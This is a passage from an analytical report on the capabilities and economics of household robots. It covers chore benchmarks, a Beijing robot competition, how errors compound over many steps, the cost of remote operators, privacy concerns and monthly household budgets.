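| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Varied clothes in ordinary homes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag |
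| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | No complete recipes |

The best evidence is for laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. The startup DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. A family's washing is more varied than commercial laundry towels, which are nearly identical.

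For tidying, the grade is based mostly on one model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which put clothes in laundry baskets and made beds in homes not in its training data. In the kitchen, different robots did different tasks. Figure's humanoid, which Rivière and Denain price at $130,000, loaded and started a dishwasher only about 40% slower than a person, but it didn't handle cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robots wiped counters and washed a greasy pan.

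The main obstacle was transferring what a robot had learned to new settings. Most demonstrations showed a robot that engineers had trained for one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that it would work anywhere else. Such a robot can be enough for a warehouse, where the owner controls the surroundings, but a home changes when a family buys new pans or moves the furniture.

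Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain worry less about speed because someone who is out of the house loses nothing if the laundry takes half an hour. This is true of a single chore, but the hours add up. An American household spends about nine hours a week on indoor cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up. A robot three times as slow as a person would need about four hours a day to do all of it, and one ten times as slow would need about thirteen, more than three times NEO's battery life. If the robot works two hours a day, it replaces less than five hours of a person's work a week at the faster speed and about an hour and a half at the slower one. A slow robot therefore either saves little time or runs for more hours a day and wears out sooner.

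By one estimate, a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. The comparison is with a professional cleaner who charges $175 a visit, since weekly visits would cost as much as the robot in a little over two years. But few middle-income households pay for weekly cleaning, so the comparison suggests that the first buyers would be richer families.

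### What later results change

The clearest progress since February is in simulated kitchens. RoboCasa365 is a benchmark of 365 household tasks. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tested ten controllers on 20 of the benchmark's multi-step tasks, all of which require moving around the room. π0.5, the model behind the tidying grade, succeeded in 4% of attempts. Xiaomi Robotics 1, a newer robot foundation model, succeeded in 45%, and a system in which a large AI model directs a movement network succeeded in 49%. On a broader mix of tasks from the same benchmark, *CheckVLA* (2026) reports 36.1% for a controller with a second network that checks the robot's actions as it carries them out, compared with 16.9% for π0.5.

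The best controllers have therefore improved greatly but still fail at least half the time. π0.5's low score suggests that success at one chore doesn't reliably predict success at another. The score doesn't disprove π0.5's success in real bedrooms, since a simulator differs from a home in many ways.

Trials on real robots are smaller and have had similar results. The best system in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* completed 13 of 20 trials on two tasks, while an earlier system completed five. In *MobiAgent* (2026), a robot had to open a door, collect and throw away bottles, and clean a table. It completed the whole job 20% of the time with the paper's system and never with π0.5 alone. In *From Foundation to Application* (2026), the model LingBot-VLA-2.0 outperformed π0.5 on long tasks, but both models still did worse when the robot started from a different position and had to handle unfamiliar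 objects.

Robots' cooking has improved beyond the grade it was given. Rivière and Denain noted that in the most capable demonstrations, people had peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), one robot chopped tomatoes and carried them to an induction cooker with a prepared egg mixture, and another robot cooked the stir-fry. The robots did most of the steps in a complete dish, which would justify a grade of "Significant limits in lab". Epoch's definition also requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Generalist's GEN-1.5 has learned short, simple tasks that quickly, but not recipes.

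Laundry is now close to a small pilot deployment, because Weave's Isaac 0 is already in use. Its occasional remote corrections shouldn't disqualify it, since Epoch gave warehouse picking its top grade even though Amazon's robot sometimes calls for human help. But Isaac 0 still needs help with whole categories of clothing. X Square and Tau have brought tidying to paying customers too, but people work beside the robots or steer them, so "Validated in lab" is still the fairer grade for what robots can tidy alone. The newer results on kitchens and rubbish don't justify a higher grade for either.

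### The household event at the Beijing robot games

In August 2026 the World Humanoid Robot Games held a household event for the first time. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) reports that 38 teams competed in a Beijing apartment for up to 300 points. Tidying the living room was worth 75, folding clothes 100, and washing and hanging laundry 125. During the chores, a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then resume. Robots lost points for collisions and dropped items. The time limit was 30 minutes, according to *叠衣服做家务* (CCTV, 2026), a report on the teams' training.

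If a person intervened at any point, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and halved its score. A robot that earned 60% of the points without help would beat one that a person steered to a perfect score. The rule encourages autonomy, but a robot can rank high without doing the chores well.

The runner-up, a humanoid called Qiyuan H1, completed every household task by itself, with its AI running on board (赵 (2026), in *世界人形机器人运动会上 “启元H1”家政赛道获佳绩*). This was a longer chain of chores than in most of Epoch's evidence. But an ordinary buyer couldn't prepare a robot the way these competitors did. The Qiyuan H1 team had worked on it for more than three months, and CCTV showed competitors practising in mock-ups of the contest rooms and recording the same movements repeatedly.

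Other robots did expensive damage. 辰聪 reports that some scratched the casings of a wardrobe and a washing machine, and that one pulled off a door handle. Gong Xiao, one of the organisers, told the *Beijing Daily* (2026) that the autonomous robots had done better in the preliminary rounds than many people expected, but that a slight change in an object's material, softness or angle could still lead them to make a wrong decision. At the same games a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.85 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Science and Technology Daily's *赛场照见人形机器人新跨越* (2026). Engineers can rehearse running on a track millions of times in simulation, but they can't do the same for handling a wardrobe in a stranger's home.

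### How small errors add up

A chore is a series of steps, and one failed step can spoil it. If each step has a chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of completing all *n* steps is *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Loading a dishwasher after dinner could easily take 100 steps if the robot has to find, lift, turn and place each plate. A robot that got each step right 99% of the time would look excellent in a short video, but it would finish the whole job without a mistake only about one evening in three.

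In practice, steps don't fail independently. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026) tested robots on simulated tasks that require memory. In one, the robot had to pick up two objects in turn and put each in the correct place. With the most successful controller, 84% of runs got as far as the first pickup, 54% placed the first object correctly, and 16% placed both correctly. Success averaged about 74% per stage, but later stages mostly went worse than early ones. In another task, π0.5 opened and closed a drawer in 84% of runs and found the target in 38%, but it stopped searching at the right time in only 16%, an error that better hands wouldn't fix.

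Retrying makes a robot much more reliable. If it notices each mistake and gets one more try with the same chance of success, a step that works 95% of the time on the first try works 99.75% of the time overall, and ten such steps all succeed about 98% of the time. This only helps when the mistake is reversible, so a robot can recover from dropping a sock but not from breaking a glass.

Partial success also has some value. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,350 simulated attempts at seven long household tasks by robots whose memory of the home was sometimes wrong. The best planning method finished 45.3% of the tasks but completed 71.7% of the work on average. How much unfinished work helps a household depends on the task, since folding seven shirts out of ten is more useful than loading a washing machine without starting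 it.

### Remote operators and what they cost

When a NEO's owner books a 1X employee to guide it through an unfamiliar chore, the employee steers it with a virtual-reality headset. Oitzman reports that the owner can mark "no-go" zones for the robot and that the system can blur people's faces. 1X can use a recording of each session to train the robot to do the chore alone. Merritt notes that a Wall Street Journal reporter saw NEO do several chores in a test before the launch, and that a person steered it through all of them.

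Weave's brief corrections provide data on the points where the robot gets stuck, while 1X's sessions record whole chores.

The cost of either method depends on how many robots one operator can look after. The table assumes that a robot works 60 hours a month, about two hours a day, and that an operator costs $20 an hour.

| Robots per operator | Hours of operator time per robot | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
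| 1 | 60 | $1,200 |
| 5 | 12 | $240 |
| 10 | 6 | $120 |
| 50 | 1.2 | $24 |

With one operator per robot, 25 hours of work would use up NEO's entire $499 monthly fee. Holson, writing about workplaces, called that ratio "an obvious non-starter". He expected the big change at about five robots per operator, because beyond that nobody can watch all the camera feeds, and the robots have to recognise when they are stuck and ask for help. His budget assumed that the problem was "mostly" solved and that one operator, paid $50,000 a year, covered 50 robots, or $1,000 a year for each robot. He had not seen that ratio in use.

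Holson added another $1,000 a year for someone on site to assign jobs and fix small problems. In a home, the owner does this work unpaid. Five minutes a day is two and a half hours a month. At $19 an hour, that time is worth about $48, twice the cost of the remote operator at Holson's ratio.

Whether a company can run 50 robots per operator depends on how often the robots fail and how long an operator takes to resolve each failure. Suppose a robot attempts one step a minute.

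| Success per step | Help per failure | Most robots per operator | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 minutes | 4 | $300 |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 20 | $60 |
| 95% | 10 seconds | 120 | $10 |
| 99% | 10 seconds | 600 | $2 |

Here, shortening each rescue saves more than improving the AI. Cutting the error rate to a fifth lowers the bill to a fifth, but cutting each rescue from five minutes to ten seconds lowers it to a thirtieth. This favours Weave's approach as long as the failures are small, because an operator can nudge a sleeve flat in ten seconds but can't mop up spilled detergent.

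The limits in the table hold only if operators are never idle, which is unrealistic. If 50 robots each need help 2% of the time, they generate enough work on average to fill one operator's time, but two or more need help at the same moment about a quarter of the time. Some would then have to wait, perhaps in the middle of a task. If each needed help 1% of the time, calls would overlap only about 9% of the time, but the operator would be idle for more than half the shift. A large call centre smooths out these peaks better than a small one, so remote help, like training, should cost less per robot as the fleet grows.

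When a person supervises continuously, a robot that takes three times as long to do the dishes costs three times as much in wages, so a slow robot is cheap only if it can work unsupervised.

AI may eventually take over some of the supervision. Anthropic tested general-purpose AI models as supervisors of a trained movement network and found that newer models are better at recognising when a proposed action will fail. Even the strongest models made the robot slightly worse at tasks the network could already do alone, but they helped with tasks it couldn't do. Makers now pay people for that kind of help, so AI supervisors could cut wage costs before the robots themselves become reliable.

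### Privacy limits the help people will accept

Remote operation works only if households let strangers look inside their homes. 辰聪 cites surveys in which about half the respondents felt uneasy about having a humanoid at home, mainly because of physical danger and spying. He also cites a Chiba University survey of 4,890 people in Japan, in which 80% were willing to share health data with medical institutions but only 40 to 50% with robot companies. These figures are second-hand, and the Chiba survey results concern health data rather than views inside the home. Still, if close to half of households refuse remote help, makers can't rely on it to sell robots to everyone.

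Privacy settings also make the robot less useful. If the bathroom is a no-go zone, the robot can't collect towels or empty a washing machine there. Blurring faces barely limits what the robot can do, but it doesn't hide letters, medicines or the layout of the house. A family that turns off remote help altogether has to rescue the robot when it fails. If the robot succeeds 52% of the time, the family would save less than three minutes per ten-minute chore.

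Hiring operators in low-wage countries would cut costs but could make the privacy problem worse. At $5 an hour, an operator who looked after five robots would cost each household $60 a month instead of $240. Some customers would accept this arrangement to save money, but others would object to sending video of their homes to a country where they would have little chance of enforcing their rights.

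Weave's ten-second corrections show remote operators less of the home than an hour-long session does, and better AI would reduce this exposure further. But a robot that sends no video to people may still send it to a data centre, and must do so if a remote model plans its work. Running all the AI on the robot avoids this but requires a more expensive computer.

### Tesla's practice fleet

Tesla plans to train its robots without putting them in people's homes. On Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, Musk said that Optimus's AI still needed much more work before the robot would be useful for open-ended tasks, and Lambert reports that the company was still working on problems with the AI's architecture. A month earlier, the robots in Tesla's factories were working only in closely supervised areas, on tasks that engineers had programmed individually.

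Musk also blamed a shortage of data. Tesla's cars record how people drive, but no comparable fleet of humanoids exists. "We actually need to make a lot of Optimi," he said, as quoted in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise many different tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. The robots first learn from recordings of people. They then improve by trial and error, which Tesla calls self-play, in simulation and in the real world, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (Yicai, 2026). Tesla also expects to fit a new chip, with roughly ten times the computing power of the current one, around April 2027.

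If 10,000 robots practised 20 hours a day, they would produce about 8,300 years of recordings annually, and 20,000 robots would produce about 16,700. With 20,000 robots, Tesla would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years of recordings in six years. The parts for the fleet would cost $550 million to $1.1 billion at Morgan Stanley's estimate of $55,000 per robot. Spread over a million sales, that would add $550 to $1,100 to the cost of each robot sold.

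An hour of practice may teach a robot less than an hour of demonstration, because a robot learning by trial and error spends much of its time failing. Practice would also wear out the robots, whose hands are already fragile, and a practice hall can't easily match the variety of ten thousand homes. Tesla plans its first deliveries for late 2027, for dangerous or repetitive industrial work, so its plan includes no household deliveries before 2028.

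### Should customers supply the missing data?

Oitzman reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, thinks the data gap is easier to close in homes than in warehouses or factories. Homes offer variety, which Generalist found to matter more than the amount of data. If 10,000 NEOs worked two hours a day, they would record about 830 years of data a year. That is a tenth of what Tesla's smaller practice fleet could produce, but it would come from up to 10,000 different homes.

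Robots will also fail in real homes, which gives them failures to learn from. The Chinese startup 恩戈罗, founded by a co-founder of the carmaker Li Auto, plans to put its first 2,000 robots into homes in 2027. Li Xiang, who leads its model training, told 辰聪's source that today's robot data contains "only success, no failure", although robots need failures to learn by trial and error.

辰聪 objects that customers pay for the robot and then collect data for its maker. Suppose a household gets five hours of remote help a month, two of which give usable recordings. A Chinese data company would charge about $234 for two hours of recordings, and in North America the labour alone would cost about $580. 1X would get the same recordings for $100 in wages, and the customer would also pay it a subscription fee. On these figures, 1X could afford to offer early customers a large discount in return for their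 data.

A company also probably doesn't need thousands of paying customers to learn from homes. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and it tidied unfamiliar homes almost as well as a model trained in those homes. A company could rent 100 homes or pay 100 families to take part. Sunday plans a similar trial of Memo in 50 homes. Such a trial should teach a robot the ordinary cases, but rare ones, such as a cat asleep in the laundry basket, may take thousands of homes to collect, which is the best argument for selling early.

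Early customers may be happy with this bargain if they understand it. People who buy a first-generation device often enjoy watching it improve, and 1X promises new abilities with every software update. But a middle-income family, unlike an enthusiast who can spare $20,000, needs the robot to save time from the first month. Buying is also riskier than subscribing. If NEO never learns to do the dishes, a subscriber can stop paying after six months, while a buyer is left with a $20,000 robot that 1X doesn't allow anyone to resell.

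## A worked monthly budget for a household robot

This monthly budget combines the costs of the body and the controller. It uses round, illustrative numbers because nobody has yet measured most of its inputs for a household robot.

The estimate of the benefit comes from Altman Solon's survey. If a robot saves six hours a week and the household values each hour at $14, the robot is worth $364 a month (6 × $14 × 52 ÷ 12). The six hours exclude the time the owner spends giving instructions and fixing mistakes.

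On the cost side, the household pays cash for a robot that lasts five years and then has no resale value. Upkeep costs 10% of the price each year. Remote help costs $15 an hour, including the time operators spend waiting for calls. Leaving out computing and power for now, the ownership formula becomes

monthly cost = *P*/60 + *P*/120 + $15 × *h* = *P*/40 + $15 × *h*

where *P* is the robot's price and *h* is the hours of remote help it needs each month.

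### Four combinations of price and help

| Robot | Price per month | Upkeep | Remote help | Total | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000, an hour of help a day | $333 | $167 | $450 | $950 | −$586 |
| $5,000, an hour of help a day | $83 | $42 | $450 | $575 | −$211 |
| $20,000, an hour of help a month | $333 | $167 | $15 | $515 | −$151 |
| $5,000, an hour of help a month | $83 | $42 | $15 | $140 | +$224 |

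Only the cheap robot that needs little help is worth its cost. An hour of help a day costs more than the robot's whole benefit, so the household would lose money even if the robot were free. The purchase price and upkeep of a $20,000 robot alone come to $500 a month, which also exceeds the benefit.

Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives the highest price the household can pay without losing money:

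*P* = 40 × ($364 − $15 × *h*) = $14,560 − $600 × *h*

Each extra hour of help a month therefore lowers the affordable price of the robot by $600. The robot can cost almost $14,000 with one hour of help a month, but only about $8,600 with ten. If the robot costs $5,000, the household can afford about 16 hours of help a month, or roughly half an hour a day.

Limiting an operator's help to half an hour a day requires a fairly independent robot. If the robot takes three times as long as a person, the faster end of Rivière and Denain's range, it has to work 78 hours a month to save a person 26 hours. Half an hour a day is about a fifth of that working time, so each operator has to look after about five robots. Tau's cleaning service started with one operator per robot.

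### Adding computing and power

Electricity is a very small part of the budget. iFixit, a repair website, lists NEO's battery at 842 watt-hours and its running time at four hours, so the robot uses about 210 watts on average. Over 78 hours, it would use about 16 kilowatt-hours, which cost a little over $3 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Computing could cost almost nothing or more than everything else combined. A $5,000 robot can't contain a $5,000 computer module, so suppose its movement network runs on a data-centre GPU that costs $3 an hour and serves five robots. That comes to 60 cents per hour of robot work, or $47 a month. Computing and power together add about $50 a month, which raises the cheapest case from $140 to $190. The break-even price with an hour of help a month falls to about $12,000, and the $5,000 robot can have only 25 minutes of help a day.

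If a large general-purpose model directed the robot instead, at $18 an hour, computing would cost about $1,400 a month. The budget for the $5,000 robot allows at most $2.80 an hour. If the cost of the same performance fell fourfold a year, it would reach $2.80 an hour in about 16 months. If it fell tenfold a year, that would take about 10 months. But today's performance may not be good enough for a robot that gets only an hour of help a month.

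### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The baseline for both robots is one hour of help and $50 of computing and power a month. The computing and power cost rises or falls with the hours the robot works.

| Changed assumption | $5,000 robot, monthly gain or loss | $20,000 robot, monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$174 | −$201 |
| Lasts two years | +$49 | −$701 |
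| Lasts eight years | +$205 | −$76 |
| Upkeep is 33% of price a year | +$78 | −$584 |
| Upkeep is $75 a month at either price | +$141 | −$109 |
| Saves one hour a week | −$88 | −$463 |
| Saves ten hours a week | +$383 | +$8 |
| Time is worth $10 an hour | +$70 | −$305 |
| Time is worth $19 an hour | +$304 | −$71 |
| Takes ten times as long as a person | +$57 | −$318 |
| Household borrows the price at 10% interest | +$151 | −$293 |

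The $5,000 robot goes from a monthly gain to a loss if it saves one hour a week instead of six, because its benefit falls from $364 to $61. No other change in the table has this effect. The $20,000 robot produces a net gain only if it saves ten hours a week, which is more than the average American household spends on cleaning and laundry.

A robot that saves an hour a week could still be worth buying if it were very cheap. After paying for an hour of remote help and $8 of computing and power, the household would have about $37 a month left, enough to buy a robot priced at about $1,500. Without remote help, it could pay about $2,100. Matic's $1,245 floor cleaner costs less than either amount.

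Lifespan matters more for the expensive robot. If it lasts two years instead of five, the $20,000 robot costs $500 more a month, while the $5,000 one costs only $125 more. An extra hour of remote help each month adds $15 whatever the robot's price, so the controller's reliability becomes relatively more important as bodies get cheaper.

Setting upkeep at 10% of the price is a weak assumption, because many repairs cost about the same for a cheap robot as for an expensive one. A flat $75 a month is probably more realistic, and it narrows the gap in monthly cost between the two. If NEO's three-year warranty covered all upkeep during that time, the average monthly cost of a $20,000 robot would fall from $565 to $465, which is still well above the benefit.

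Changing one assumption at a time also hides the combined effect of several disappointments. A $5,000 robot that lasted only two years would still leave the household $49 a month better off, and one that saved only three hours a week would leave it $17 better off. Both faults are plausible in an early model, and a robot with both would leave the household $108 a month worse off.

### A simple wheeled robot

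Isaac 1 costs more than the cheap robot in these examples but should need less help. At $7,999, its price and upkeep come to $200 a month. If operators make 100 ten-second corrections a month, their help costs about $4. With computing and power at the same hourly rate as before, each robot would have to save the following amount of time to break even:

| Robot | Hours saved a week to break even |
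|---|---|
| $5,000 robot, an hour of help a month | 2.7 |
| Isaac 1, lasting five years | 3.9 |
| Isaac 1, lasting two years | 7.7 |
| $20,000 robot, an hour of help a month | 9.8 |

Isaac 1 might save four hours a week in a large, untidy household, since *This Week in Robotic Learning #14* puts the average time spent picking things up and putting them away at five and a half hours. If it saved only two hours, it would be worth about $4,000 at $14 an hour, or about $5,750 at $19.

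The simple robot's advantage therefore depends on whether the household has enough of the few chores it can do. A family with three children may have four hours of picking up and folding a week, while a couple in a small flat may have less. A humanoid that could do every chore would suit more households, but to justify its $20,000 price it would have to do nearly all of a household's chores.

### Where domestic help is cheap

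Where cleaners charge less than $14 an hour, a robot's work is worth no more per hour than their rate. Emirates 24/7's *In India, $1 housekeepers spark a consumer, worker frenzy despite safety risks* reports that home help costs about $30 an hour in the United States, $7 in China and $1 in India. At $7 an hour, six hours of work a week is worth $182 a month, slightly less than the $190 a month that the $5,000 robot costs.

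Investors are subsidising the Indian price. One of the companies, Urban Company, lost about $4 on each home-help order in the last quarter of 2025. But ordinary wages are not much higher than the subsidised price. The Week's *Tech vs living wages* (2026) found that workers in Mumbai, Pune, Noida and Bengaluru earn an average of 117 to 160 rupees an hour for cleaning and dishwashing, or about $1.25 to $1.70. Those in Chennai, Ahmedabad and Ghaziabad earn 50 to 90 rupees.

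At $1.50 an hour, the robot's six hours of work a week are worth $39 a month. Even if it needed no remote help or computing, the household could pay only about $1,560 for it. An hour of an operator's time at $15 would cost as much as ten hours of a cleaner's, so remote operators would have to earn local wages. Some customers might pay more for the convenience, but probably not enough. One man in Bengaluru, who paid about 100 rupees an hour for help after moving house, told Reuters that he wouldn't pay 400 or 500. Even at 400 rupees, the robot's work would be worth about $111 a month, less than the $125 a month that a $5,000 robot costs in price and upkeep.

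The comparison is different for live-in help, which households pay for by the month. In Hong Kong, the minimum wage for foreign domestic helpers rose to HK$5,220 a month (about $665) in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong lifts foreign domestic helper minimum wage by 2.35 pct* (2026). Employers who don't provide free food must add at least HK$1,236, which brings the total to about $820. A $5,000 robot would cost less than a quarter of that a month, but a family would save money only if the robot did everything the helper does, which often includes cooking and looking after children.

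### Why buyers may want a much lower price

At the break-even price of $12,000, an American household would need the robot's entire five-year life to recover its money. Few buyers would accept that. If they want to recover the price in *T* months, the most they can pay is

*P* = $299 ÷ (1/*T* + 1/120)

where $299 is the monthly benefit after remote help, computing and power, and the 1/120 accounts for upkeep. For a payback period of one year, the limit is about $3,300, little more than a quarter of the break-even price.

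Research on other purchases suggests that most people are more patient. Newell and Siikamäki (2015), in *Individual Time Preferences and Energy Efficiency*, surveyed 1,217 American homeowners. On average, they wanted a more efficient water heater to repay its extra cost in 3.5 years. The survey also asked them to choose between $1,000 in one month and a larger sum in twelve months. Their answers implied that they wanted an average return of 19% a year for waiting, with a median of 11%. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) calculates a higher median, 35%, from 43 earlier studies of how people value future benefits.

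Indian car buyers appear less patient. *Willingness to Pay and Attitudinal Preferences of Indian Consumers for Electric Vehicles* (2021) estimates that they would pay about 9,300 rupees more for an electric car that saved them 100 rupees a week, a payback period of less than two years. But the paper notes that the model behind this estimate understates how much buyers value future savings.

The table applies these standards to the American robot budget. Its yearly returns are calculated as if each year's savings arrive at the end of the year.

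| What the buyer wants | Highest price |
|---|---|
| To break even over five years | $12,000 |
| A return of 11% a year | $9,700 |
| Payback in 3.5 years | $9,300 |
| A return of 19% a year | $8,400 |
| Payback in 2.5 years | $7,200 |
| A return of 35% a year | $6,500 |
| Payback in 93 weeks | $5,400 |
| Payback in one year | $3,300 |

Ordinary impatience can therefore explain a limit of $6,500 to $9,700, but not one of $3,300. Doubt about whether the robot will work could explain the lower limit. Suppose a household wants a 19% return and would stop paying for help and computing if the robot turned out to be useless. It would pay $8,400 if it were certain the robot would work, but only about $3,300 if it thought the chance was one in three. Such doubt is reasonable for a new product and should fade if early owners are satisfied. Altman Solon's respondents said they would trust independent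 reviews and recommendations from friends and family.

Buyers may also be waiting for prices to fall. Altman Solon cites a Goldman Sachs finding that humanoid prices fell by 40% in a year. If they fell that much again, a household that waited a year to buy a $12,000 robot would save $4,800 and give up about $2,400 in benefits net of upkeep and other running costs.

The payback period greatly affects how many robots the industry has to build before the price falls far enough. If production costs start at Jiang's figure of $14,000, with a 40% gross margin and a 20% learning rate, makers could sell a robot for $12,000 after building about 320,000 humanoids in total, and for $3,300 after building about 18 million.
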